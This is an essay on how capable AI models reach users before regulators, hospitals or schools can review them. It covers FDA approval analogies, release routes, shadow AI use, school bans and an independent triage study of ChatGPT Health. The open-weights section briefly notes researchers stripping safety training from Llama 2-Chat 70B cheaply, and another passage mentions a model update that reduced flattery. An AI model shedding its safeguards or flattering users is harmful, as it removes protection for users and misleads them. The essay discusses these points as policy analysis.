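# When capable AI reaches users before institutions can review it

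## Safety review before release and the ways AI models reach users

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug and from the Federal Aviation Administration to sell a new type of airliner. For most of their short history, general-purpose AI models have reached the public without such approval. The company that trains a model decides when it is ready, and soon after the launch anyone with a phone can use it for help with homework, a tenancy dispute or a question about chest pain. That began to change in 2026, when the US government became involved in some releases.

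The debate is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A checkpoint is any point before or during release at which someone can inspect a model and refuse it, delay it or attach conditions. The reviewer may be a regulator, a hospital's purchasing committee, a school board, or an outside laboratory if the developer has agreed to wait for its verdict.

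### What a checkpoint needs

Effective safety review requires the power to refuse a product, access to it, the skill and time to test it, and a way to attach conditions to an approval or withdraw it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain why the power to refuse and the testing belong together. They study approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. The regulator needs test results to make an informed decision, and it needs the power to refuse so that it doesn't have to rely on the firm to act on bad results. This power also influences firms long before the regulator uses it, because a company with more products in development has a reason to test more than it otherwise would and to stay on good terms with the regulator.

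Most AI-enabled medical devices in the United States have come to market through the route that the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* describes. The maker submits evidence that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The maker may not market the device until the FDA sends a letter agreeing, and the decision usually takes up to 90 days. If the FDA says no, the maker can return with new data or try a different route. A later change that could significantly affect safety needs a new submission. The review is limited, because the FDA does not typically inspect the factory before clearance and the maker has to show only that the device is as safe as its predecessor.

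The riskiest medical devices need full premarket approval, and the FDA can attach conditions to it. Under the federal rule, *§ 814.82 Postapproval requirements* (eCFR), these can include limits on sale, distribution or use. According to the FDA's *PMA Postapproval Requirements*, the maker must also report every year, and the agency can withdraw approval if the maker fails to meet any postapproval requirement.

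A hospital that buys software has no such statute behind it, but it can put together the same parts on a smaller scale. Suppose a hospital is considering a program that drafts discharge notes. It can refuse the program at any point before it signs the contract. It can ask for a trial, have clinicians and security staff look for mistakes, and take a few months to decide. It can also write into the contract who may use the program, where patient data may go and when the hospital can cancel. Any of these parts can fail on its own. Without a trial, the hospital has to rely on the vendor's marketing, and without competent testers, it learns little from the trial. If half the doctors already use a similar program on their own phones, the hospital can still refuse to buy this one, but its refusal will do little to keep such programs out of use.

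Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug-style review carries over well to frontier models. Drug review depends on conditions so reliable that people rarely notice them: the product is an identifiable molecule, the firms are known, regulators can see that trials are taking place, and toxicologists know many of the likely harms in advance, such as liver damage. With frontier AI, it is hard to say what the regulated product is, several companies may be involved, and nobody has a full list of what could go wrong. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) raises the same concern about how models are used. Prompting and further training can make one model behave very differently on tasks that look similar, so a test of the bare model may miss where harm occurs. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* concludes that drug-style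 review translates best to particular applications and poorly to the general model underneath.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) instead recommends requiring approval for general models before release, with the burden of proof on developers, and separate approval for applications in high-risk areas. The institute concedes that device review looks at safety in narrow contexts and would need new methods for general models. The objection seems strongest when a reviewer hopes to certify a model as safe for everything, and weaker when the reviewer asks a narrower question, such as whether the model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen.

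### Before the sale and after it

Regulators can also act once a product is on the market, by ordering new warnings or removing it from sale. A case from 1937 shows the danger of relying on that power alone. The S.E. Massengill company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug used to treat strep throat. Its laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested the liquid for toxicity before the company shipped 633 crates. It contained diethylene glycol, a deadly compound found in antifreeze. The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to get the shipments back, but more than 100 people had died by the time they recovered the last 234 gallons, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI.

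In 1938, Congress passed a law that made firms submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, but it gave the agency only 60 days to refuse. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials for effectiveness as well as safety. So even a regulator that can block a product may lack the time or evidence to use that power well.

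Review before sale delays useful products along with harmful ones, and compliance is expensive. It also assesses the product only as it is on the day of the test. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that AI models can gain abilities from sources other than training, for example when developers learn to combine them in more complex systems, and that a test before release cannot easily anticipate those gains. This is a good argument for continued monitoring, but testing before release is still useful because it can catch existing faults before they reach users.

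Most consumer software never went through safety review before release. Companies released word processors, search engines and social networks when they chose to, and answered for the consequences later, if at all. Even in medicine, the FDA has authority only over software functions that meet the legal definition of a device, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Congress has excluded several kinds of software from that definition, including software for hospital administration, for a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, and for some forms of advice to clinicians. The agency has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995. As of June 2026, none of them appeared to use generative AI, which produces text or images, although one patient-facing application had received a "breakthrough" designation in March.

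The common complaint that AI companies have removed the old checkpoints has more substance where an institution used to choose the tool than where someone plans a holiday with a chatbot, which bypasses no one. For example, a doctor may put patient notes into a personal account, a pupil may get tutoring from a product that the school never assessed, or an official may draft a decision with one that the department never bought. In these cases, people use AI without a review that existed or would ordinarily have taken place.

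### Four routes to the user

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The ways a model reaches users differ in who holds that file and who acts as an intermediary between it and the user.

In a consumer release, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and offers the model directly to users through an app or website, with no institution in between. After release, the developer can still filter requests, close accounts or quickly replace the model.

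The developer also keeps the weights when it offers an API, an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. A start-up might use the API to build a legal assistant. This puts another business between the developer and the user, and that business decides whether to check anything itself.

An enterprise licence gives an organisation's staff access to a model under a contract. The model may be identical to the one in the consumer app, but someone at the organisation has to sign the contract, which gives the organisation a chance to review the model first. Large cloud companies also sell access to organisations, with their own controls. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how Amazon's service sets permissions by account and role, while Google's adds an explicit consent step for advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

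With open weights, the developer publishes the model file itself. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately, study it, adapt it to a neglected language and stop depending on a handful of suppliers. But in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) note that the developer can no longer monitor or limit the use of a downloaded copy, revoke access to it, update its safeguards or retire it. They cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. A reviewer who tests the published version therefore learns rather little about the altered versions that follow, and nearly everything depends on what happens before release. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards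 and documentation before release because they can hardly monitor open weights afterwards. The industry has no common standard for deciding when a model is fit to publish in this form.

### Degrees of openness

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts AI releases into six levels, rather than the usual "open" and "closed": fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open, which adds the training data and other components. Staged release means releasing a system in steps, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, and harder for the developer to control.

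Solaiman treats gating (restricting access to selected users) as a further choice. A developer can gate a hosted model, an API or even a download. Restrictions on downloads are fragile because one recipient can pass the file to another. In 2022, Stability AI first hosted its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) supplied much of the reasoning for restricting access to hosted models. Model weights are both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, so a developer can let people use a model without giving them its weights. Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access, and it has two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing the use controls by retraining the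 model or building a copy.

Holding back the dangerous part of the information gives a developer only coarse control over how a model is used. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. Its researchers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, and then they could do everything. A hosted service allows finer distinctions, because the developer can permit one use and forbid another, watch for violations, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

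The obvious objection is that this gives a great deal of power to companies with something to sell. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and adds that open publication spreads the freedom to use a technology without giving the public any say over how others use it. The second point is a good one, but the first depends on institutions that somebody would have to build. Where they are missing, the company selling the technology also decides who can use it. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, found companies' access decisions ad hoc and opaque. They proposed that developers commit in advance to the conditions under which they would widen or withdraw access for each group of users.

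Openness is also a poor guide to how many people a model reaches. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability, or whether a developer has released something, from accessibility, or whether people can use it in practice. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but running even a slimmed-down version took at least eight high-end processors, at a cost of about $200,000 in early 2025. GPT-4's weights were secret, yet anyone who could type could use it through a chat window. Consumer apps like this sit well towards the closed end of Solaiman's gradient, but they are the easiest way for most people to use a model. An easy interface helps people with no technical training, including criminals as well as nurses and shopkeepers. Having more users also makes misuse harder to police.

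### What a gate is for

Arguments about requiring safety review before release often go wrong because people want different things from the review. One purpose is to find faults the maker missed. This takes skill, good access and time, and it works only for faults that show up in a test. Some faults appear only after millions of people have used the product in ways no tester imagined.

Another purpose is to stop misuse, which may happen even when the product works perfectly. The risk depends on who gets it, so a single inspection before launch is not enough. The gate has to check identities or filter requests for as long as the model is in service.

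Safety review before release can also give others time to prepare. If a new model is unusually good at finding security holes, a delay lets the makers of browsers and operating systems fix their software before attackers can use the model. The delay helps even if the model is eventually approved, though a leak or a rival's release can leave them less time. Even some opponents of licensing support this purpose. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a drug-style approval process for tools that generate speech looks like an unconstitutional restraint on speech, but accepts that cybersecurity defenders may reasonably get powerful new models early.

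## How consumer release goes around the institutions that used to check

Suppose a doctor at the hospital considering a program to draft discharge notes already has ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, on a phone. The hospital may need months to get the program's first draft into a patient's record. The doctor can do it in about a minute with ChatGPT, which may use the same model as the program.

### Two paths to the same model

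Perhaps the head of a hospital ward complains that doctors lose hours to paperwork, and a committee decides that software might help. The hospital asks vendors how often their products make mistakes and where patient data goes. Its lawyers read the contract, and its security staff look for ways the data could leak. If nobody objects, fifty doctors try the product for two months while a colleague checks its drafts against the patients' records. Then a named official approves the purchase, and the hospital trains its staff. Hospitals vary, and a small clinic may get through all of this in an afternoon, but someone can stop the process at every step.

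The doctor with the phone opens the app and pastes in a note. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe a Health tab where a patient at home can connect medical records and get personalised explanations of them. Some checks remain. The developer has tested the model and can filter requests, and the doctor can read the draft before using it. But the developer is checking its own product, and the doctor has only a few drafts from which to judge the model.

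A vendor has a reason to answer a hospital's questions because it could lose a large contract, whereas OpenAI loses at most one subscription if a doctor deletes the app. Consumer release also skips the pilot, where someone had the job of looking for mistakes and writing them down. A doctor working alone may notice a wrong dose, correct it and tell nobody, so the next doctor has to catch the same mistake.

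It also becomes harder to tell who is responsible for a mistake. If a product the hospital approved leaves an allergy out of a discharge note, the official who approved it can switch it off for the whole hospital. If the doctor's own app makes the same mistake, the hospital may never learn that an AI model wrote the note. The patient can still complain about the doctor or sue the developer, but only after being harmed.

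Both paths exist within ChatGPT. When OpenAI added GPT-6 on 7 October 2026, it started with paying customers and planned to include free users from the next day. In Enterprise workspaces, which organisations pay for and manage, availability depended on the administrator's settings. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra, the first model in the series, released in September, more tightly. Astra was off by default in eligible Enterprise and university workspaces until the workspace's owner enabled it for everyone or for particular roles. For GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a model for life scientists, administrators at approved companies got a two-week preview to decide who would have access, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's notices.

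OpenAI builds a checkpoint into its product for customers who have an administrator. Access is off by default, so if a busy administrator does nothing, the staff don't get Astra at work. But any of them can pay for a personal account without the organisation's approval.

### No fixed version to review

Consumer apps often change after a hospital tests them, so the version in a pilot may not be the one in use the next month. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened GPT-5.2's reasoning time at two settings on 10 January 2026 because users preferred faster answers. It also accidentally lowered a third setting, "Extended", which people choose when they want more careful work, and restored it on 4 February. Anyone who tested Extended during those 25 days was testing a weaker version than users had before and after.

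Other changes were deliberate. In March 2026 OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT, and existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. On 29 October it made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for free users but did not change the main model on its Plus and Pro plans. Two people using "GPT-6 in ChatGPT" may therefore get rather different answers. Such changes can be hard to test for. OpenAI wrote that an earlier update to tone and relevance dealt with "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks".

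Institutions that build on the API get more stability than people who use the app. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 in October, it left both available through the API, so a hospital with its own software could keep using the version it had tested.

Frequent updates also fix problems. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. That October it updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. A hospital that insisted on a frozen version would have had to wait for improvements like the GPT-5 update, or do without them.

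Companies also replace whole models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to ScriptByAI, and began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, at first for a limited set of organisations, according to LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI*, and GPT-6.2 arrived on 17 November. The gaps between these releases were 77, 56 and 75 days, all shorter than the 90 days that the FDA may take to review a medical device similar to one already on sale.

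Schools can take longer. New York City's school system proposed rules on AI in March 2026 and did not settle on a policy for the coming year until 2 September, as Mills Rodrigo reported in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026). GPT-5.5 was available in ChatGPT for 174 days, and OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from the app on 23 December, 167 days after launch. A six-month review that began on launch day would end after users of the app could no longer choose the model.

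The comparison is a little unfair, because a school policy covers many products at once and doesn't have to change with every version. A reviewer can also assess how a vendor tests its updates instead of assessing each one. This is probably the only workable way for an institution to approve a consumer app. But a hospital can't use it to find out how often the current model gets doses wrong, which a pilot was meant to measure.

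### How many people meet a fault first

Consumer release also changes how many people use a model before anyone outside the company has reviewed it. Let u be the number of people who use it on a given day, p the share of uses that meet some fault, and T the number of days until review. If each person uses the model once a day, the number of affected uses is:

E = u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … + u_Tp_T

ChatGPT's launch shows how fast this sum can grow. OpenAI released it as a free "research preview" on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users in as little as five days (Fortune, 2023). The bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users the following January, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history (Cyprus Mail, 2023).

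If daily use had risen steadily from zero to 100 million people over 60 days, it would have averaged 50 million people a day, for a total of 3 billion user-days (a user-day is one person using the product on one day). A fault affecting one user-day in 10,000 would have occurred 300,000 times. If OpenAI had admitted only 1% of those people each day, the fault would have occurred 3,000 times over 30 million user-days.

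The effect of a 1% cap depends on when people are admitted. Admitting a million people on the first day and nobody after that could also be described as a 1% cap, but it gives 60 million user-days because the service is full from the start.

The 3 billion figure is an upper limit because most people who use a product in a given month don't use it every day. UBS estimated an average of about 13 million visitors a day in January, and Gizmodo reported UBS's December figure as about six million. With 31 days in each month, that makes roughly 590 million user-days, or about a fifth of 3 billion. The same fault would have occurred 59,000 times. The hospital's pilot, with fifty doctors over 60 days, produces only 3,000 user-days.

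ChatGPT is now far larger. It had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, up 200 million in two months, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry. Each of them uses it on at least one day a week, which adds up to at least 1.2 billion user-days a week. At that rate, ChatGPT matches the total for its first two months in about three and a half days. Its users don't all use the same model, so a fault in one model reaches only some of them, but a new default model for free users now starts with an audience that ChatGPT took years to build.

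The formula counts a bad recipe and a missed heart attack equally, so a reviewer would want to weight each fault by the harm it does. Nobody knows p in advance, and review is largely meant to find it out. Capping the number of users also does little about deliberate misuse, because one capable criminal among the 1% may be enough to cause serious harm.

### Personal accounts at work and in clinics

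Staff can still use a product that their institution has decided not to buy. Employers call this "shadow AI", which mostly means staff using their own AI accounts for work without approval. Several companies have tried to measure it, and their estimates differ widely.

Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% of UK employees have used unapproved consumer AI at work, with 51% doing so every week. In a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees by the career site Resume Now, 76% had used AI tools they had found themselves, according to HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports that in Lenovo's survey of 6,000 employees of large organisations, a much smaller share, between a fifth and a third, used AI outside the IT department's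 control.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. Microsoft's 71% includes anyone who has ever done it. Resume Now counted tools that workers had chosen themselves, which some employers may allow. In the same survey, 41% said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance, so many of them may have had no rule to break. The sponsors also have interests, since Microsoft sells AI that employers can approve and Lenovo sells equipment to the IT departments whose control it was measuring. Relying on any one of these percentages would be unwise, but even the lowest would mean the practice is common.

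The executives and senior managers who would normally approve AI tools or enforce a ban often use unapproved AI themselves. The security news site Cybernews surveyed more than 1,000 US employees and found that 59% used unapproved AI, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. Among executives and senior managers, the figure was 93%.

In December 2025, CITE Research surveyed 518 US health professionals, half of them administrators and half care providers, for Wolters Kluwer (2026), a company that sells information software to hospitals. Forty per cent had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work, and one in ten said they had used one for direct patient care. Wolters Kluwer separately reported that 17%, or about 88 people, admitted using one for any purpose. The true share could be higher, because people may be reluctant to admit breaking a rule. Some may not have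 known the rule, since only 29% of care providers and 17% of administrators were aware of the main policies on AI.

Among the care providers who had used such tools, 45% said they mainly wanted to work faster. A doctor who finishes discharge notes an hour early notices the benefit, but the risk to patients' data is invisible and may never lead to harm.

Consumer release sometimes lets employees use an AI tool before their employer has reviewed it. In the spring of 2023, engineers at Samsung pasted internal source code into ChatGPT. Samsung then banned generative AI tools on company devices and internal networks, according to a company memo reported by Bloomberg. It worried that it could not easily retrieve or delete data stored on another firm's servers. A purchasing review would normally have settled where such data went, and on what terms, before engineers used the tool.

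### What schools could block

Some school districts tried to regain control by banning ChatGPT. Los Angeles did so in December 2022, within weeks of the launch, and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland followed. None of these districts could block it on students' own phones at home, where they do much of their homework.

New York's ban was also milder than it sounded. David Banks, who ran the city's schools at the time, said the district had put ChatGPT on a list of restricted websites along with YouTube, Netflix and Roblox, and that any school could ask for access. The district could still review these requests and refuse them. But in May 2023 Banks announced in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that the city would embrace the technology, and wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked its potential. By August, Los Angeles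 was considering a more permissive policy too. In October, when ChatGPT had been public for ten months, New York announced an AI Policy Lab to guide its approach (Klein, 2023, *180 Degree Turn*).

Three years later both cities restricted AI again. New York's draft rules of March 2026 rated almost all pupil use yellow on a traffic-light scale, which left the decision to individual teachers. Parents protested, and in June the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, delayed the rules and conceded that the draft "missed the mark". The district also paused software purchases over the summer. On 2 September it banned AI tools for pupils up to eighth grade (roughly age 14) for the school year and allowed a limited set of approved tools in high schools. The same day, Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for its estimated 378,000 students. Like the 2022 ban, it applies to the district's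 own devices.

By this time, much AI was built into other products. New York officials said they were disabling AI features in 38 programs already in use in the city's schools, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026), though they did not name the programs. Blocking a website does not disable such features, so a district that wants to control them has to go back and inspect the software already in its classrooms.

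The moratoria give both districts a year to work out a longer-term policy, time they didn't have in 2022. Whether they learn much from it will depend on what they measure. Pupils will still have chatbots at home, so the districts can find out how lessons go without AI in the classroom, but not how children fare without AI at all.

### What early release teaches, and what waiting costs

OpenAI explained its early release of ChatGPT in its launch post (OpenAI, 2022). It acknowledged that the model sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers and sometimes followed harmful instructions. The company described the release as a step in "iterative deployment", in which it applies what it learns from each release to the next. It asked users to report bad answers, hoping to find problems it did not know about, and was especially interested in harm that might arise in ordinary use, without anyone trying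 to trick the model.

The arithmetic gives this argument some support. A fault that affects one use in 10,000 would turn up 0.3 times on average in the hospital's 3,000 user-days, so about three pilots in four would miss it. Users of a public release find such a fault almost at once. Institutions also learned from early access. Banks wrote that many New York teachers were already using generative AI when the district began to consult them, including at a Queens middle school where teachers tried it for lesson plans and grading, and pupils checked its answers for accuracy. A committee in November 2022 probably could not have known what to ask a vendor about a kind of product that hardly any teacher had used.

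Fortune (2025) reported similar evidence from businesses, citing an MIT study of more than 300 public AI projects, with interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders. Only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions, but employees at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work. The researchers concluded that this unofficial use often brought a better financial return than formal projects and showed companies what worked. An employee can drop a useless tool after a day and lose little, but financial return is weak evidence of privacy or safety.

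The effect of a cap on early users depends on how people find faults. Suppose the simple launch again has a fault in one use in 10,000, and the developer notices it after 100 cases and then needs two weeks to fix it. In the open release, the hundredth case comes on the second day. With a 1% cap, it comes after about eleven days. Up to this point, 100 uses have gone wrong either way, and the cap has only delayed the discovery. But the cap limits how many more uses go wrong during the repair. By the time of the fix, the open release has produced about 19,000 affected uses and the capped one about 520.

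The case for open release is strongest when a fault is easy to recognise and quick to repair, as with the version of o4-mini that OpenAI withdrew within a week. It is much weaker for harms that take months to show, such as pupils learning less because a chatbot does their homework. Even a hundred such cases can go unnoticed, and by the time someone has done the study, millions of pupils may have been affected.

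The argument also depends on someone collecting the lessons. OpenAI sees what happens on its servers, but a school district doesn't. In 2026, more than three years after Banks promised to gather and share what teachers were finding, New York officials admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI their schools were using.

Delay also does harm. Microsoft estimates that generative AI saves UK employees about 12 billion hours a year, worth more than £207 billion. If that were right, withholding these tools from the whole economy would lose a billion hours for every month of delay. Microsoft sells such tools, however, and some of the time saved on a first draft is lost if someone has to correct it later. Even if the benefit is much smaller, a slow review can do real harm, particularly to people who have no other help. A delay by a single institution does less harm, because many of its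 staff will use the tools without waiting. The harm falls mainly on the doctors and teachers who follow the rules, who also receive most of whatever protection the review provides.

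## Health advice: a product launched before independent evaluation

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space inside ChatGPT where people can ask about symptoms and test results and connect their medical records. OpenAI had tested it with doctors, but no hospital or regulator had to approve it first. On 23 February *Nature Medicine* published the first independent safety test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The team, mostly from the Mount Sinai health system in New York, reported that the product missed about half of the emergencies they put to it. Other researchers soon disputed what that figure meant.

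### Medical device or wellness product

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. An app that counts steps to encourage exercise is excluded as healthy-lifestyle software, but an app on the same watch that checks the wearer's pulse for signs of an irregular heartbeat is a medical device. Classification therefore depends heavily on the maker's stated purpose, though the FDA can also consider how the company designs and promotes the product.

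A chatbot is hard to classify because people ask it all sorts of questions. Someone might ask for an iron-rich recipe, then what a low iron result means, and then whether their breathlessness can wait until Monday. The recipe is plainly a wellness matter. The question about breathlessness calls for triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and in a hospital a trained nurse would usually answer it.

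OpenAI presents ChatGPT Health as a wellness product. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), it wrote that Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but also that doctors had helped shape how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that such products work as triage tools whatever the disclaimer, because millions of people use them that way.

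OpenAI has also asked for clearer law, urging the FDA in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) to set out a workable route to market for consumer AI medical devices. It objected that the agency usually assesses devices disease by disease and so might demand data on every disease a chatbot could discuss, which OpenAI called "neither feasible nor necessary". As with drug-style review, the objection is weaker against a narrower requirement, such as evidence on a few dozen emergencies where bad advice is most likely to kill someone.

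Congress exempted software that advises doctors from medical device regulation, but only if the doctor can check the basis for the advice. Software that advises patients gets no such exemption, so on paper the law is stricter for a patient triage tool than for one used by doctors. However, a tool for patients is not regulated as a device at all if it counts as a wellness product.

### What a hospital would have asked for

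If a hospital wanted to use ChatGPT Health on its website to tell patients whether to come in, its lawyers would probably start with privacy. Under HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy, a hospital that gives patient records to a supplier needs a contract requiring the supplier to protect them. According to OpenAI's help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, neither HIPAA nor these contracts apply to the consumer product. OpenAI offers hospitals the contracts with a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare. It also promises consumers some protection, including that it won't train its main models on their health conversations, but patients can't negotiate over that promise as a hospital could.

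The hospital's doctors would want to know how often the product tells someone with an emergency to wait. They would need this measured on cases the vendor had never seen, with separate figures for patients who have blood test results and those who can only describe how they feel. They might also ask for a nurse to take over doubtful cases, and for the vendor to give notice before changing the model.

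OpenAI had some relevant evidence in January. Over two years, more than 260 doctors had commented on its models' answers more than 600,000 times. It also tested the model behind Health on HealthBench, its own benchmark, which scores answers against criteria that doctors wrote. A careful hospital would still have run its own trial, because OpenAI was selling the product and had also designed the tests and reported the results.

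### A small group at first

OpenAI began with a small group of early users from a waitlist. People with ordinary free or paid accounts could apply unless they lived in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Euronews (2026) noted that these places have stronger rules on health and data, but OpenAI did not explain the exclusion in its launch post. If the rules were the reason, they kept the product from several hundred million people without any official having to refuse it.

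OpenAI expected to open Health to all users within weeks, but the waitlist lasted until 23 July, when the company began a general release to adults in the United States.

After the study came out, OpenAI told Medical Economics that only a limited number of people had access to Health. Mount Sinai's press release about the study, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), gives Health about 40 million daily users, but that figure is for ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI had reported that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about healthcare, and Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) included the number two days before Health launched.

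So a fault found only in Health would have reached far fewer people than the press release implied. But people without Health could ask ordinary ChatGPT the same questions, and OpenAI reported in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that even people with Health had more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated space. A reviewer who inspected only that space would have missed most of the health advice its users were getting.

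### What the Mount Sinai team tested

Ramaswamy and colleagues collected responses from the ChatGPT Health website between 9 and 11 January, within days of the launch. They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood test results, which made 60 short case descriptions, or vignettes. They then varied four details: the patient's race (white or Black), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether something like a lack of insurance stood in the way of care, and whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion. They tested each vignette with all 16 combinations of these details, for a total of 960 responses.

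Three doctors had set the right level of urgency for each vignette on a four-step scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. They accepted only one level for half the vignettes and two neighbouring levels for the other half.

In cases with only one correct triage level, ChatGPT Health chose it 93% of the time when the patient could wait weeks and 77% of the time when the patient needed a doctor within two days. It did much worse at the extremes, with 48.4% correct for emergencies and 35.2% for patients who could stay at home. The corresponding error rates are 51.6% (33 of 64 responses) and 64.8% (83 of 128). The paper's abstract lists the two accuracy figures straight after the words "most dangerous failures", so they are easy to mistake for error rates. In every missed emergency, the product advised seeing a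 doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It told most of the patients who could have stayed at home to book an appointment, and told none to go to the emergency department.

All 64 responses to emergencies came from four vignettes about two conditions: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health missed the asthma emergency in 28 of 32 responses and the diabetic one in 5 of 32. When the team separately tested a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery, it missed none in 128 responses. The 52% figure therefore suggests a specific weakness with conditions that are still getting worse, and is a poor estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in general. In one asthma answer, the model correctly described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, but then discounted it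 because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

A friend's or relative's opinion made a clear difference only where the doctors accepted two levels of urgency. In those cases, the recommended urgency shifted in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) without such an opinion and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one. The paper reports an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), where the odds are the chance that a shift happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The raw counts give a ratio of only about 4.5. The higher figure comes from a statistical model that accounts for repeated tests of the same vignette.

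Some of the relatives' remarks were false alarms, although reports of this result usually mention only those that played down the symptoms. Of the 40 shifts in the chatbot's advice, 21 were towards less urgent care. Thirty of the 32 shifts that followed a remark stayed within the range the doctors accepted. A chatbot giving way to a relative's opinion is a concern, but it seldom led to unsafe advice in this test.

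The results on suicide are more troubling. ChatGPT is supposed to show a banner linking to the 988 crisis line when a user may be at risk. For one patient who mentioned a specific method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal blood results, which don't make a suicidal person any safer. The banner appeared for four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

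### The dispute over the answer format

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in practice. The company mainly objected that people hold conversations with the product and answer its follow-up questions. The researchers' prompt made the model pick one of four letters after a single message, without asking any questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues had expected some of this criticism and argued that their test was, if anything, too easy, because real patients leave out symptoms that a doctor would write down.

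In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format mattered. They first gave five general-purpose models 17 new scenarios. In an asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

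This looked like strong support for OpenAI, and an early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance. The team withdrew that conclusion after a second experiment, in which they gave the original 60 vignettes to six models and varied the wording and the answer format separately.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Missed emergencies, four vignettes |
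|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

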